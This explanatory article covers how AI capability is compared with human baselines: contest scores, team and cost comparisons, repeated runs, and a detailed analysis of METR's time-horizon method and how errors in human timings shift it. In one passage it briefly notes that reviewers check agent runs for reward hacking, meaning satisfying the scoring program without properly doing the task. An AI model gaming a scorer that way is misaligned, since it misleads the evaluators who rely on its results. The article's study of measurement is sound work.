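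A contest's medal cutoff can also serve as a baseline. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports an AI score of 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants compete individually. That is 48% above the gold-medal cutoff of 361.12 but only 7% above the best contestant's score of 498.27.

By July 2026 an AI system could beat the pooled answers of all its human opponents in a programming contest final. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. None of the finalists solved problems C or E, so they would have been at least two problems behind even as a team.

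The same event had a second division, in which contestants keep improving a solution to an open-ended problem until time runs out. Przemysław Dębiak, who had won that division the year before, told Understanding AI (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026) that human contestants would perhaps have to keep working for several extra days, or longer, to reach the same score. He was unsure of that figure. His guess expresses the AI's lead in time instead of points, and time is often easier to interpret when the points have no meaning outside the contest.

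### What a team adds, and what it costs

An ICPC team has three people who share one computer for five hours, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Computer Science Team Achieves Best-Ever Finish at Programming Contest World Finals*. That is 15 person-hours of work. If an agent solved the same problems in one hour, its time ratio would be 0.2 on elapsed time and 0.07 on person-hours. The better measure depends on whether the comparison is about meeting a deadline or paying wages.

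Evaluators can also count an agent's time as either total working time or elapsed time. In the FrontierMath competition, o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes a problem. It would need two to eight hours to do all 23 problems in sequence, but about 20 minutes if 23 copies worked at once. Each human team spent 18 to 22.5 person-hours over four and a half elapsed hours. An evaluator who compares the agent's 20 minutes with the team's 20 or so person-hours counts the time saved by parallel work for the agent but not for the team.

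In TasteVal, the models' cost advantage over the experts, about 32 to 1, was far larger than their advantage in time. Models took a median of 48 hours by the clock, and the experts worked a median of 67 hours, which is nearly two weeks of a normal job. Much of the work was waiting for experiments to finish, and a better researcher can't speed up the chips they run on.

A team can bring together skills that no single person has and catch mistakes that one person would miss, but it also has to spend time coordinating. Herbold (2026) includes this time in a simulation of software teams of people and AI agents, in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* Each developer works 40 hours a week, including one hour communicating with each teammate. This leaves each person 36 hours in a team of five and 31 in a team of ten, so the larger team has 310 useful hours out of 400 paid hours. Supervising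 an agent takes up to 2.5 hours a week, and someone who supervised 16 agents without good documentation would have no time for anything else.

Both overheads are assumptions, but leaving them out would mean assuming they are zero. An evaluator makes that assumption when estimating a team's cost by dividing a project into tasks and adding up the hours.

Herbold simulated two-year projects in 432 scenarios and looked for the cheapest mixed team in each. Total cost included wages, payments for AI use and the damage from bugs that reached customers. He compared these teams with the cheapest human-only teams, leaving out scenarios that required 1,000 features a week, which no human team in the simulation could deliver. A cost ratio above 1 in the next table means the mixed team was cheaper.

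| Assumed agents | AI cost per feature written | Bugs per feature | Human-only cost ÷ mixed-team cost (median) | Scenarios in which agents save money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ability | $7.60 | 0.03 | 6.13 | 98.8% |
| Medium ability | $3.80 | 0.05 | 3.35 | 87.7% |
| Low ability | $2.28 | 0.20 | 1.11 | 55.6% |
| Low ability, very high price | $76.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 44.4% |

Depending on their ability and price, agents in the simulation cut the cost of software to about a sixth or raise it slightly. Ability has a much bigger effect than price. Making low-ability agents 33 times as expensive lowers the cost ratio (cost without agents divided by cost with them) only from 1.11 to 0.93, while switching to high-ability agents at about three times the price raises it to 6.13. This is because a serious bug in a released product costs between $25,000 and $7 million, depending on the kind of software,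 so avoiding bugs saves far more than using cheaper agents.

The median cost ratio also rises with the amount of work. With high-ability agents, it is 2.18 for projects that need three features a week and 23.79 for those that need 75. With low-ability agents, it is 0.81 and 4.70, so using them loses money on the smaller projects but saves money on the larger ones.

The human baseline in these comparisons is strong. Herbold tried 10,890 ways of organising each human-only team and kept the cheapest, which few real managers could do. He also assumed that human-only teams don't build up technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make code harder to change. However, he took the agents' bug rates from their failures on a public coding benchmark and describes these estimates as optimistic. He assumes that high-ability agents introduce 0.03 bugs per feature, compared with 0.08 for a senior developer.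 The sixfold saving depends on that gap, and Herbold says the model still needs checking against real projects.

### Many cheap runs against one attempt

An evaluator can often run an agent many times for the price of one person's attempt and keep the best result. This raises the agent's score just as pooling raises a group's. In the earlier example, 40% of tasks are out of reach and the chance of solving each of the others is 50%. An agent with those odds solves 30% of tasks in one run, 45% in two and 58% in five, but never more than 60%.

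Real models also gain less from repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 especially hard problems. Each run solved six, and the two together solved eight. Independent runs would have solved about 11 together.

More elaborate ways of using many attempts can change whether a model reaches a human standard. One of the models that Ginsburg describes scored 291 on the 2025 olympiad problems, below the gold threshold of 438.3, and 468 with a method that generates, tests and refines many different solutions. The system entered in 2026 had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants, but those limits don't cap how many candidate solutions a system can try before it submits one.

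Keeping the best result also requires a way to recognise it. A client who receives ten different legal memos has no answer key, as a benchmark would, and must pay someone to read them all. When the job is to make a program pass a set of tests, choosing takes almost no work. Jaffe and Sherburn account for this when they measure the gain from repeated runs. They keep the run that did best on data the model could check itself against, then report that run's score on hidden data. The gain therefore counts only if the model could have picked the better run without seeing the answers.

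The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to match the number of attempts, comparing the average run with the average person, or the best of three runs with the best of three people. Another way is to match the budget. In TasteVal, an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour. One expert attempt therefore cost as much as 32 runs, and the three attempts behind a typical task's baseline cost as much as 97. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the best of up to three runs, so how well the best of 32 would do is unknown. They think that agents given as much money as the experts could do significantly better.

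Matching budgets doesn't always favour the AI. Aliyeva (2026) reports in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* that an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat all 804 programmers in a four-hour contest, at a cost of about $1,300. At $119 an hour, one person's four hours would cost $476, so the agent cost as much as 2.7 human attempts. But a firm that didn't know in advance who would win would have to pay all 804 people, about $383,000 at the same rate, to be sure of getting the best human entry.

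## How do human working times become a time horizon for AI?

METR's time horizon uses human working times as a measure of task difficulty. The horizon is the difficulty at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled newcomer four hours, however long the agent itself takes.

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of its paper on software tasks.

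### From tasks to human times

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97, which take people between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, supplied seven that take about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which take seconds, to measure early models such as GPT-2 that failed at longer tasks.

| Human time | Example task |
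|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 |

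Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. Some scores are continuous, such as the error of a model the agent trains. METR turns these into success or failure by setting a threshold at a human level of performance, so an agent that gets most of the way to the threshold still fails.

METR timed people differently for each of the three collections. On HCAST, contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. It discarded failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours and a fourth gives up, the human time is 4 hours. RE-Bench's baseliners were told to do as well as they could, not to finish quickly. METR therefore gave each of those tasks a human time of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had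 worked on it for seven to nine hours. For the very short tasks, METR's own staff answered the questions in a web app that timed each answer.

When METR had no successful baseline for a task, its researchers estimated the human completion time from test runs and from similar tasks that people had completed. They did this for 21 tasks, or about one in eight.

### Fitting the curve

METR runs the agent several times on each task, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. METR chooses the agent's harness beforehand, using a separate, smaller set of tasks. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task properly.

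METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task.
- t is the human time for that task.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 when x is 0.
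- log is the natural logarithm.

METR knows t for every task and whether each run succeeded. For each agent, it finds the values of h and β that best fit those results. Similar tasks count for less, because each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Nine variants of a crossword puzzle therefore count as three tasks.

The same equation is easier to interpret as odds:

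p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β

When a task's human time equals the horizon, the right-hand side is 1 and the agent has an even chance. Each doubling of the human time multiplies the odds by 2^(−β), whether the task grows from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

h(q) = h × ((1 − q) ÷ q)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has h = 4 hours and β = 0.6. For the 80% horizon, (1 − q) ÷ q is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1 ÷ 0.6 gives 0.099, so the 80% horizon is 0.099 × 4 hours, or about 24 minutes. The next table shows other points on the same curve.

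| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

If β were 1 instead of 0.6, the agent would still have a four-hour horizon at 50%, but its 80% horizon would be one hour. So two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in how reliable they are. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. The value of β also depends on the base of the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use base 2, which would turn the 0.6 in the example into 0.42 without changing the curve.

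The top row of the table helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the answer. METR publishes the 80% horizon alongside the 50% one. In the 2025 paper, the 80% and 50% horizons differed by a factor of five, but their doubling times were almost identical, at 213 and 212 days.

### What a four-hour horizon means

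The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent with a four-hour horizon might therefore finish a four-hour task in well under an hour. It may also run all night on another job without affecting its horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a manager could split them among a thousand people.

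An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes trial runs more informative for an employer than the horizon suggests, because an agent's first few attempts at a recurring task may show which group the task belongs to.

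GPT-5's results also show the method's main simplification, which is that the formula uses only one fact about each task, its human time. It therefore predicts that an agent is equally likely to succeed at any two tasks that take people two hours. METR adapted the approach from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the standard version, a question is hard if few candidates get it right. METR instead sets each task's difficulty before any agent tries it, based on how long the task takes people.

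METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which are easy to understand. The Epoch Capabilities Index also draws on item response theory, but it doesn't tie difficulty to human time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its score harder to interpret. The disadvantage of METR's scale is that some tasks, such as finding the right button on a cluttered screen, are quick for people but hard for AI, while others are the reverse. If METR added many tasks of the first type, every agent's horizon would shrink, even though neither the agents nor the people had changed.

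On the tasks METR chose, human time predicted the models' average success rate well. A straight-line fit using the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation. The relationship is looser for individual tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian find that it nearly disappears between two and 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues note that a suite with unusually easy or hard tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, which is one reason METR trusts the trend more than any single horizon.

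METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. It doesn't use release dates when fitting the success curves, so the method doesn't build in the exponential growth. In the 2025 paper, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks in the suite. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the formula but added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. METR changed the human time for 26 of the revised tasks. It also moved the tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, but most of the change in results came from the changes to the tasks and from chance.

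| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so growth looked faster. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and says the revision taught it the importance of defining which tasks a suite should represent.

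The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks, compared with six of the original 14, and estimated the rest. Even those six may not be ordinary timings, because they are probably the six RE-Bench tasks with baselines in the 2025 paper, which were all assigned a time of eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times in the whole suite are values supplied by experts.

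Longer tasks cost much more to time. Suppose three people each finish a 40-hour task at $80 an hour, under the bonus scheme METR used for HCAST. Their wages come to $9,600, their success bonuses to $4,800 and the fastest person's speed bonus to $3,200, for a total of $17,600. Nine such tasks would cost about as much as all the baselining METR had paid for when it discussed the expense in 2025, even if nobody gave up. METR had also generally stopped people at eight hours, and a 40-hour task can't be timed under that limit.

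### Horizons at the edge of the suite

The shortage of long tasks soon became a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and people had guessed how long many of those tasks take humans.

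A simplified calculation shows why the interval is so wide. If all 31 long tasks took people exactly eight hours and β stayed at 0.6, an agent that solved 60% of them would have a horizon of about 16 hours, and one that solved 70% would have a horizon of about 33 hours. Three more successes would therefore double the horizon. The real fit also uses the shorter tasks, but when an agent solves nearly all of those, they give little information about where its success rate falls to half. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

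METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extended the tests with more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

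| Measurement | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Frontier models to November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Press reports on the update say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That matches the 131 days in Time Horizon 1.1, while the original paper gave seven months. The new rate also fits METR's earlier measurements. Opus 4.5, which joined the chart in December 2025, has a horizon of 5.3 hours on the 1.1 suite. Growing from 5.3 to 40 hours in 11 months takes a doubling every 3.8 months. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the agreement is rough.

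The growth rate is better supported than the 40-hour figure. Most of the long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had estimated baselines, and the tasks in the new update are longer still, so the 40-hour figure probably rests largely on judgments of how long people would need.

Some of the new work doesn't suit a time horizon. In one test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The human baseline there is the quality of people's judgments, and the hours they spent would be a poor measure of the task's difficulty. Fitting the logistic curve also requires counting each run as a success or a failure, which is easy when a program checks the answer and much harder when experts disagree about what makes an answer good.

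## How far does the time horizon move when the human times change?

METR expresses its time horizons in human hours, so an error in those hours becomes an error in the horizon. The effect on the horizon depends on whether the error in human hours is the same for every task or grows with task length.

### One error shared by every task

If every human time were k times as long, the best fit would be the same curve with a horizon k times as long. In METR's success curve, the human time t and the horizon h appear only in the difference log h − log t. Multiplying both by k leaves that difference unchanged, and so every predicted success rate stays the same.

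Multiplying every human time by k adds log k to every point on METR's logarithmic chart. The trend line moves up or down, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend reaches any given horizon earlier or later by log₂ k doubling times. The next table shows the effect for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 320 minutes on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, using that suite's doubling time of 131 days.

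| Every human time becomes | Opus 4.5's horizon | Doubling time | The trend reaches a given horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% longer | 6 h 40 min | 131 days | 42 days earlier |
| Half as long | 2 h 40 min | 131 days | 131 days later |
| One-fifth as long | 64 min | 131 days | 10 months later |
| One-eighteenth as long | 18 min | 131 days | 18 months later |

The last two rows use a comparison by Kwa and colleagues of how fast different people fixed issues in METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. That was a small set of tasks, and the ratio may not hold for the whole suite. If it did, Opus 4.5's horizon against people who know the code would be between 18 minutes and an hour. But the trend would still reach each milestone within a year and a half of the original date, because a factor of 18 is a little over four doublings.

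### An error that grows with the length of the task

Suppose METR times one-minute tasks correctly but gets longer ones progressively wrong, so that a task recorded at t minutes really takes t^γ minutes. The best-fitting horizon h then becomes h^γ. Its logarithm is multiplied by γ, so the trend line is γ times as steep and the doubling time is divided by γ.

| γ | Real length of a task recorded at 8 hours | Doubling time |
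|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 14 h 50 min | 119 days |
| 1 (no error) | 8 h | 131 days |
| 0.9 | 4 h 19 min | 146 days |
| 0.8 | 2 h 20 min | 164 days |
| 0.5 | 22 min | 262 days |

In a January 2026 note, METR argues that even an error correlated with task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. For the true doubling time to be a quarter longer than the published one, METR would have to overstate the length of eight-hour tasks by a factor of 3.4 while getting one-minute tasks exactly right. For the true growth rate to be half the published one, again with one-minute tasks exactly right, the tasks it estimates at eight hours would have to take 22 minutes.

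Errors in the human times change the doubling time less when the trend covers a wide range of time horizons. If METR overstates the human times for the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, and the error builds up evenly over the 10,000-fold range, the doubling time changes by about 8%. But the growth from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to the 40 hours reported in November 2026 is less than eightfold. If the later figure should be 20 hours, the doubling time over those 11 months rises from 3.8 months to 5.7.

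Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, pointed out that most of METR's longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in estimating those times could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Averages and abandoned attempts

Human times also depend on how METR combines several attempts into one time. METR uses the geometric mean, which is 4 hours for attempts of 2, 4 and 8 hours, while the arithmetic mean is 4 hours 40 minutes. METR estimates that using arithmetic means would raise the average times in its data by about 25%. Neither convention is wrong, and because the change is roughly the same at every task length, its effect is like the one in the first row of the first table.

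Leaving out failures is harder to defend, because nearly half of the attempts on HCAST failed. Suppose a fourth person works on the same task for eight hours and gives up. METR still records 4 hours, although this person would have needed more than eight. With that attempt included, the four times are 2, 4, 8 and something longer, so the median lies between 4 and 8 hours. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 5.7 hours, 41% more than METR's figure.

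Survival analysis can estimate human times from both finished and unfinished attempts. Medical researchers use it when some patients leave a study before the event being studied occurs. Each finished attempt contributes its time, and each unfinished one contributes a minimum, so someone who quits after eight hours affects the estimate much more than someone who quits after ten minutes. The method normally assumes that people's reasons for stopping are unrelated to how long they would have taken. METR agrees that using it would raise the estimated task lengths, but left out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons. Given how METR paid people, some probably stopped because another task looked more profitable.

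The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) posted a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026. It reported that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. AI wrote practically all the code for it. With horizons doubling every 131 days, this increase brings each milestone forward by about seven to ten weeks.

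ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR's stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, though the public data can't be used to check this. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks would come from unusually fast people, and an ordinary engineer would need longer. γ would then be above 1, and the horizon, measured against one fixed group of people, would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. Counting only successful attempts could produce the same pattern even if METR assigned people at random, because only the strongest may finish the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

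### Noise in the task lengths

Even with perfect averaging, each human time is uncertain because people differ. In a second note, from March 2026, METR used tasks that several people had completed to estimate that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's "true" length. A task that one person finished in six hours might therefore have a true length of two hours or of 18. Under the same noise model, if three people finish the task, 80% of the averages fall within a factor of about 1.8. METR also checked times that its researchers had estimated against times that people later recorded on the same tasks, and 80% were within a factor of four.

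Random errors in the human times don't cancel out among the longest tasks in the suite. A task with a recorded length of 20 hours is more likely than most to have had a slow baseliner or a high guess. Its real length is probably shorter, so an agent that solves it gets credit for a harder task than it did. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The 80% horizon tends to be too low, because it is sensitive to tasks that are really long but have short recorded times, and an agent that fails one of these appears to have failed an easy task.

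The simpler of METR's two corrections capped human times at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours because they solved more than half of the tasks at the cap. METR took this as a sign that the long horizons weren't caused by extreme overestimates of how long the longest tasks take people.

The other correction was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove unknown errors from the data, but it is easy to add more. METR did so in three steps:

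1. It made 200 copies of the data at each of several noise levels, with extra random errors in the human times, and recalculated the horizons.
2. It fitted a curve showing how the horizon changed as the noise increased.
3. It extended that curve backwards, past the real data, to the point where the noise would be zero.

If doubling the variance of the noise multiplies a model's horizon by 1.5, for example, removing the noise should divide it by 1.5. This correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For frontier models in general, METR estimates a reduction of about 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The range is wide because, in simulations, doubling METR's estimate of the noise variance sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Reversing a 150% increase means dividing by 2.5, which is a 60% reduction.

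Noise in the human times had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it lowers only the most recent part of the trend. The long-run growth rate hardly changes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Growth from there to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every 4.5 months, and lowering the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes changes the doubling time to 4.9 months.

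An error that affects all the baseliners alike can shift the time horizons more than random errors do. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours could be 2.3 hours or 12. Including the random uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%. METR's published intervals are therefore nearly right for random error, but they don't account for the possibility that its baseliners were the wrong people for a particular comparison.

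### The curve that links human time to success

The effect of the human times also depends on the shape of the success curve. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, yet agents occasionally fail them. The fit accommodates these failures with a shallower slope, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. METR tested this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

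The same note gives the effect of several other choices.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistaken penalty on steep slopes, as METR did in March 2026 | Recent models down by up to 20% |
| Using another reasonable curve | Recent models down by up to 35% |
| Using only the tasks METR keeps private | Most models within 5–10%, Opus 4.6 down by 40% |
| Dropping the very short tasks, or weighting all tasks equally | Less than 10% |
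| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |

Opus 4.6's time horizon fell so much on the private tasks because the model did very well on five public ones from RE-Bench. METR had assigned each of those tasks eight hours, so five nominal human times moved the leading model's horizon by almost five hours. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

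The 80% horizon depends even more on how the uncertain human times are treated. Moss (2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*) let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and calculated the chance of success on a random task of each length. For the newest AI model in that analysis, this gave an 80% horizon of about five minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems.

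The two analyses treated the estimated times differently. Moss included them when calculating how much difficulty varies among tasks of equal length, so errors in the estimates counted as real differences in difficulty. The statistician used only measured times for that step. Five minutes and 84 minutes are very different answers for an employer who wants to know which jobs an agent will do reliably, and the choice between them depends largely on how accurate METR's estimates of human times were.

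### Comparing AI with human reliability

The 50% and 80% horizons hold the AI to a fixed success rate at every task length, which people don't meet either. METR's baseliners failed so often that the 50% horizon for their own attempts is about 1.5 hours. That figure includes people who gave up, ran out of time or lacked the right background, so it isn't the limit of what engineers can do. By the same measure, GPT-5 had already passed METR's human participants, with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes.

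One analyst proposed comparing the AI with people's success rate at each task length instead. The human-relative horizon is the longest task on which the AI is still more reliable than the baseliners. It was about 4.5 hours for GPT-5 and 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. When the analyst assumed that people could solve 50% of METR's longest tasks, rather than the 22% implied by METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon dropped to 35.9 minutes.

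The cause is that the two curves are almost parallel. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the logarithm of the odds of success falls along a straight line for the AI and along another for people. Using A for the AI and H for humans, the lines cross at the length t* where

log t* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) ÷ (β_A − β_H)

When the slopes β_A and β_H are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so a tiny change in either slope makes t* enormous or very small. The next table gives the success rates of an invented agent with a five-hour horizon and a slope of 0.78. The baseliners have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.74, which reproduces their 22% success rate on eight-hour tasks. The stronger people do as well as the baseliners on the shortest tasks but solve half of the eight-hour ones.

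| Human time | METR-like baseliners | Stronger people | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 89% | 92% | 96% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 71% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 22% | 50% | 41% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3% | 16% | 6% |

Against the baseliners, the agent stays ahead until tasks take about 2.7 million years. If its slope were 0.80, the curves would cross at about 1,600 years, and if it were 0.74, they would never cross. Against the stronger people, the agent falls behind on tasks longer than an hour and three-quarters. There is no evidence for any of the multi-year crossings, because METR's longest task takes only about 30 hours.

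An agent can also score better by failing easy tasks, because those failures flatten its curve and can push the crossing further out. A critic suspected that this had happened with Opus 4.5. The analyst warned against taking the 444 billion minutes literally and concluded that METR needs better human baselines. His forecast of when AI would match people at every task length changed less, moving from early to late 2026 with the stronger human assumption. For a single model, the rows of the table, such as 41% against people's 22% on eight-hour tasks, are more useful than the crossing point because they stay close to what METR measured. Even those comparisons depend on how hard the human participants tried.

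### Where human time says little about difficulty

Multiplying or stretching the human times can't correct for tasks whose human time is a poor guide to how hard they are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian looked for such tasks among the 228 in METR's suite. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which of 26 models solved it, and used a flexible curve to describe how that difficulty rises with human time. METR's method instead assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

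The fitted curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. In that stretch, a task that takes people 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes them three. A small improvement in ability is therefore enough to raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30. Raising it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

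The flat stretch mostly affects older models. The new curve substantially changes the estimates for six of them, with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curve and the straight line give nearly the same estimates. Nguyen and Fithian checked the curve on groups of tasks held out of the fit, and it predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

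Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on human hours. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the pair's own improved horizons did. So METR's chart is a good record of how AI ability on these tasks has grown, even where its conversion of ability into human hours is off. The conversion could also be wrong for tasks longer than any in the suite, because the relationship between ability and human hours may not stay straight there, and a method that assumes a straight line wouldn't reveal a bend.

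Software is also a favourable case. METR reports that horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than for its software tasks, partly because models process images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which ought to track engineers' hours, and the AI's success rate. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time was also a weak predictor of AI success. Where human time predicts success poorly, timing people more carefully won't make a horizon informative, because an AI that does one two-hour job may well fail another.

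### Which conclusions hold up

On METR's own software tasks, the growth rate changes little when the analysis changes. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. Moss used a different statistical model and found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which agrees with METR's 131 days. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, says that many curves other than the logistic give the same exponential trend. None of these checks replaces the estimated times of long tasks with measured ones, so they support the trend better up to a few hours than beyond that.

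Comparisons between models are also more reliable than the horizons themselves. Every model attempts the same tasks with the same human times, so a shared error cancels when one horizon is divided by another. METR still advises against reading much into a lead of 10% or 20%, because chance also affects the ratio.

A single model's horizon is accurate to within a factor of about two, and the strongest models' horizons are less precise than that. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Some corrections move the horizon in opposite directions. Correcting for noise in the human times lowers frontier horizons by about 30%, and counting failed attempts raises them by 28–47%. Applied one after the other, these two corrections would leave a horizon between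 10% lower and 3% higher than METR's. However, nobody has fitted both at once, and the noise correction alone could lower horizons by anywhere from nothing to 60%.

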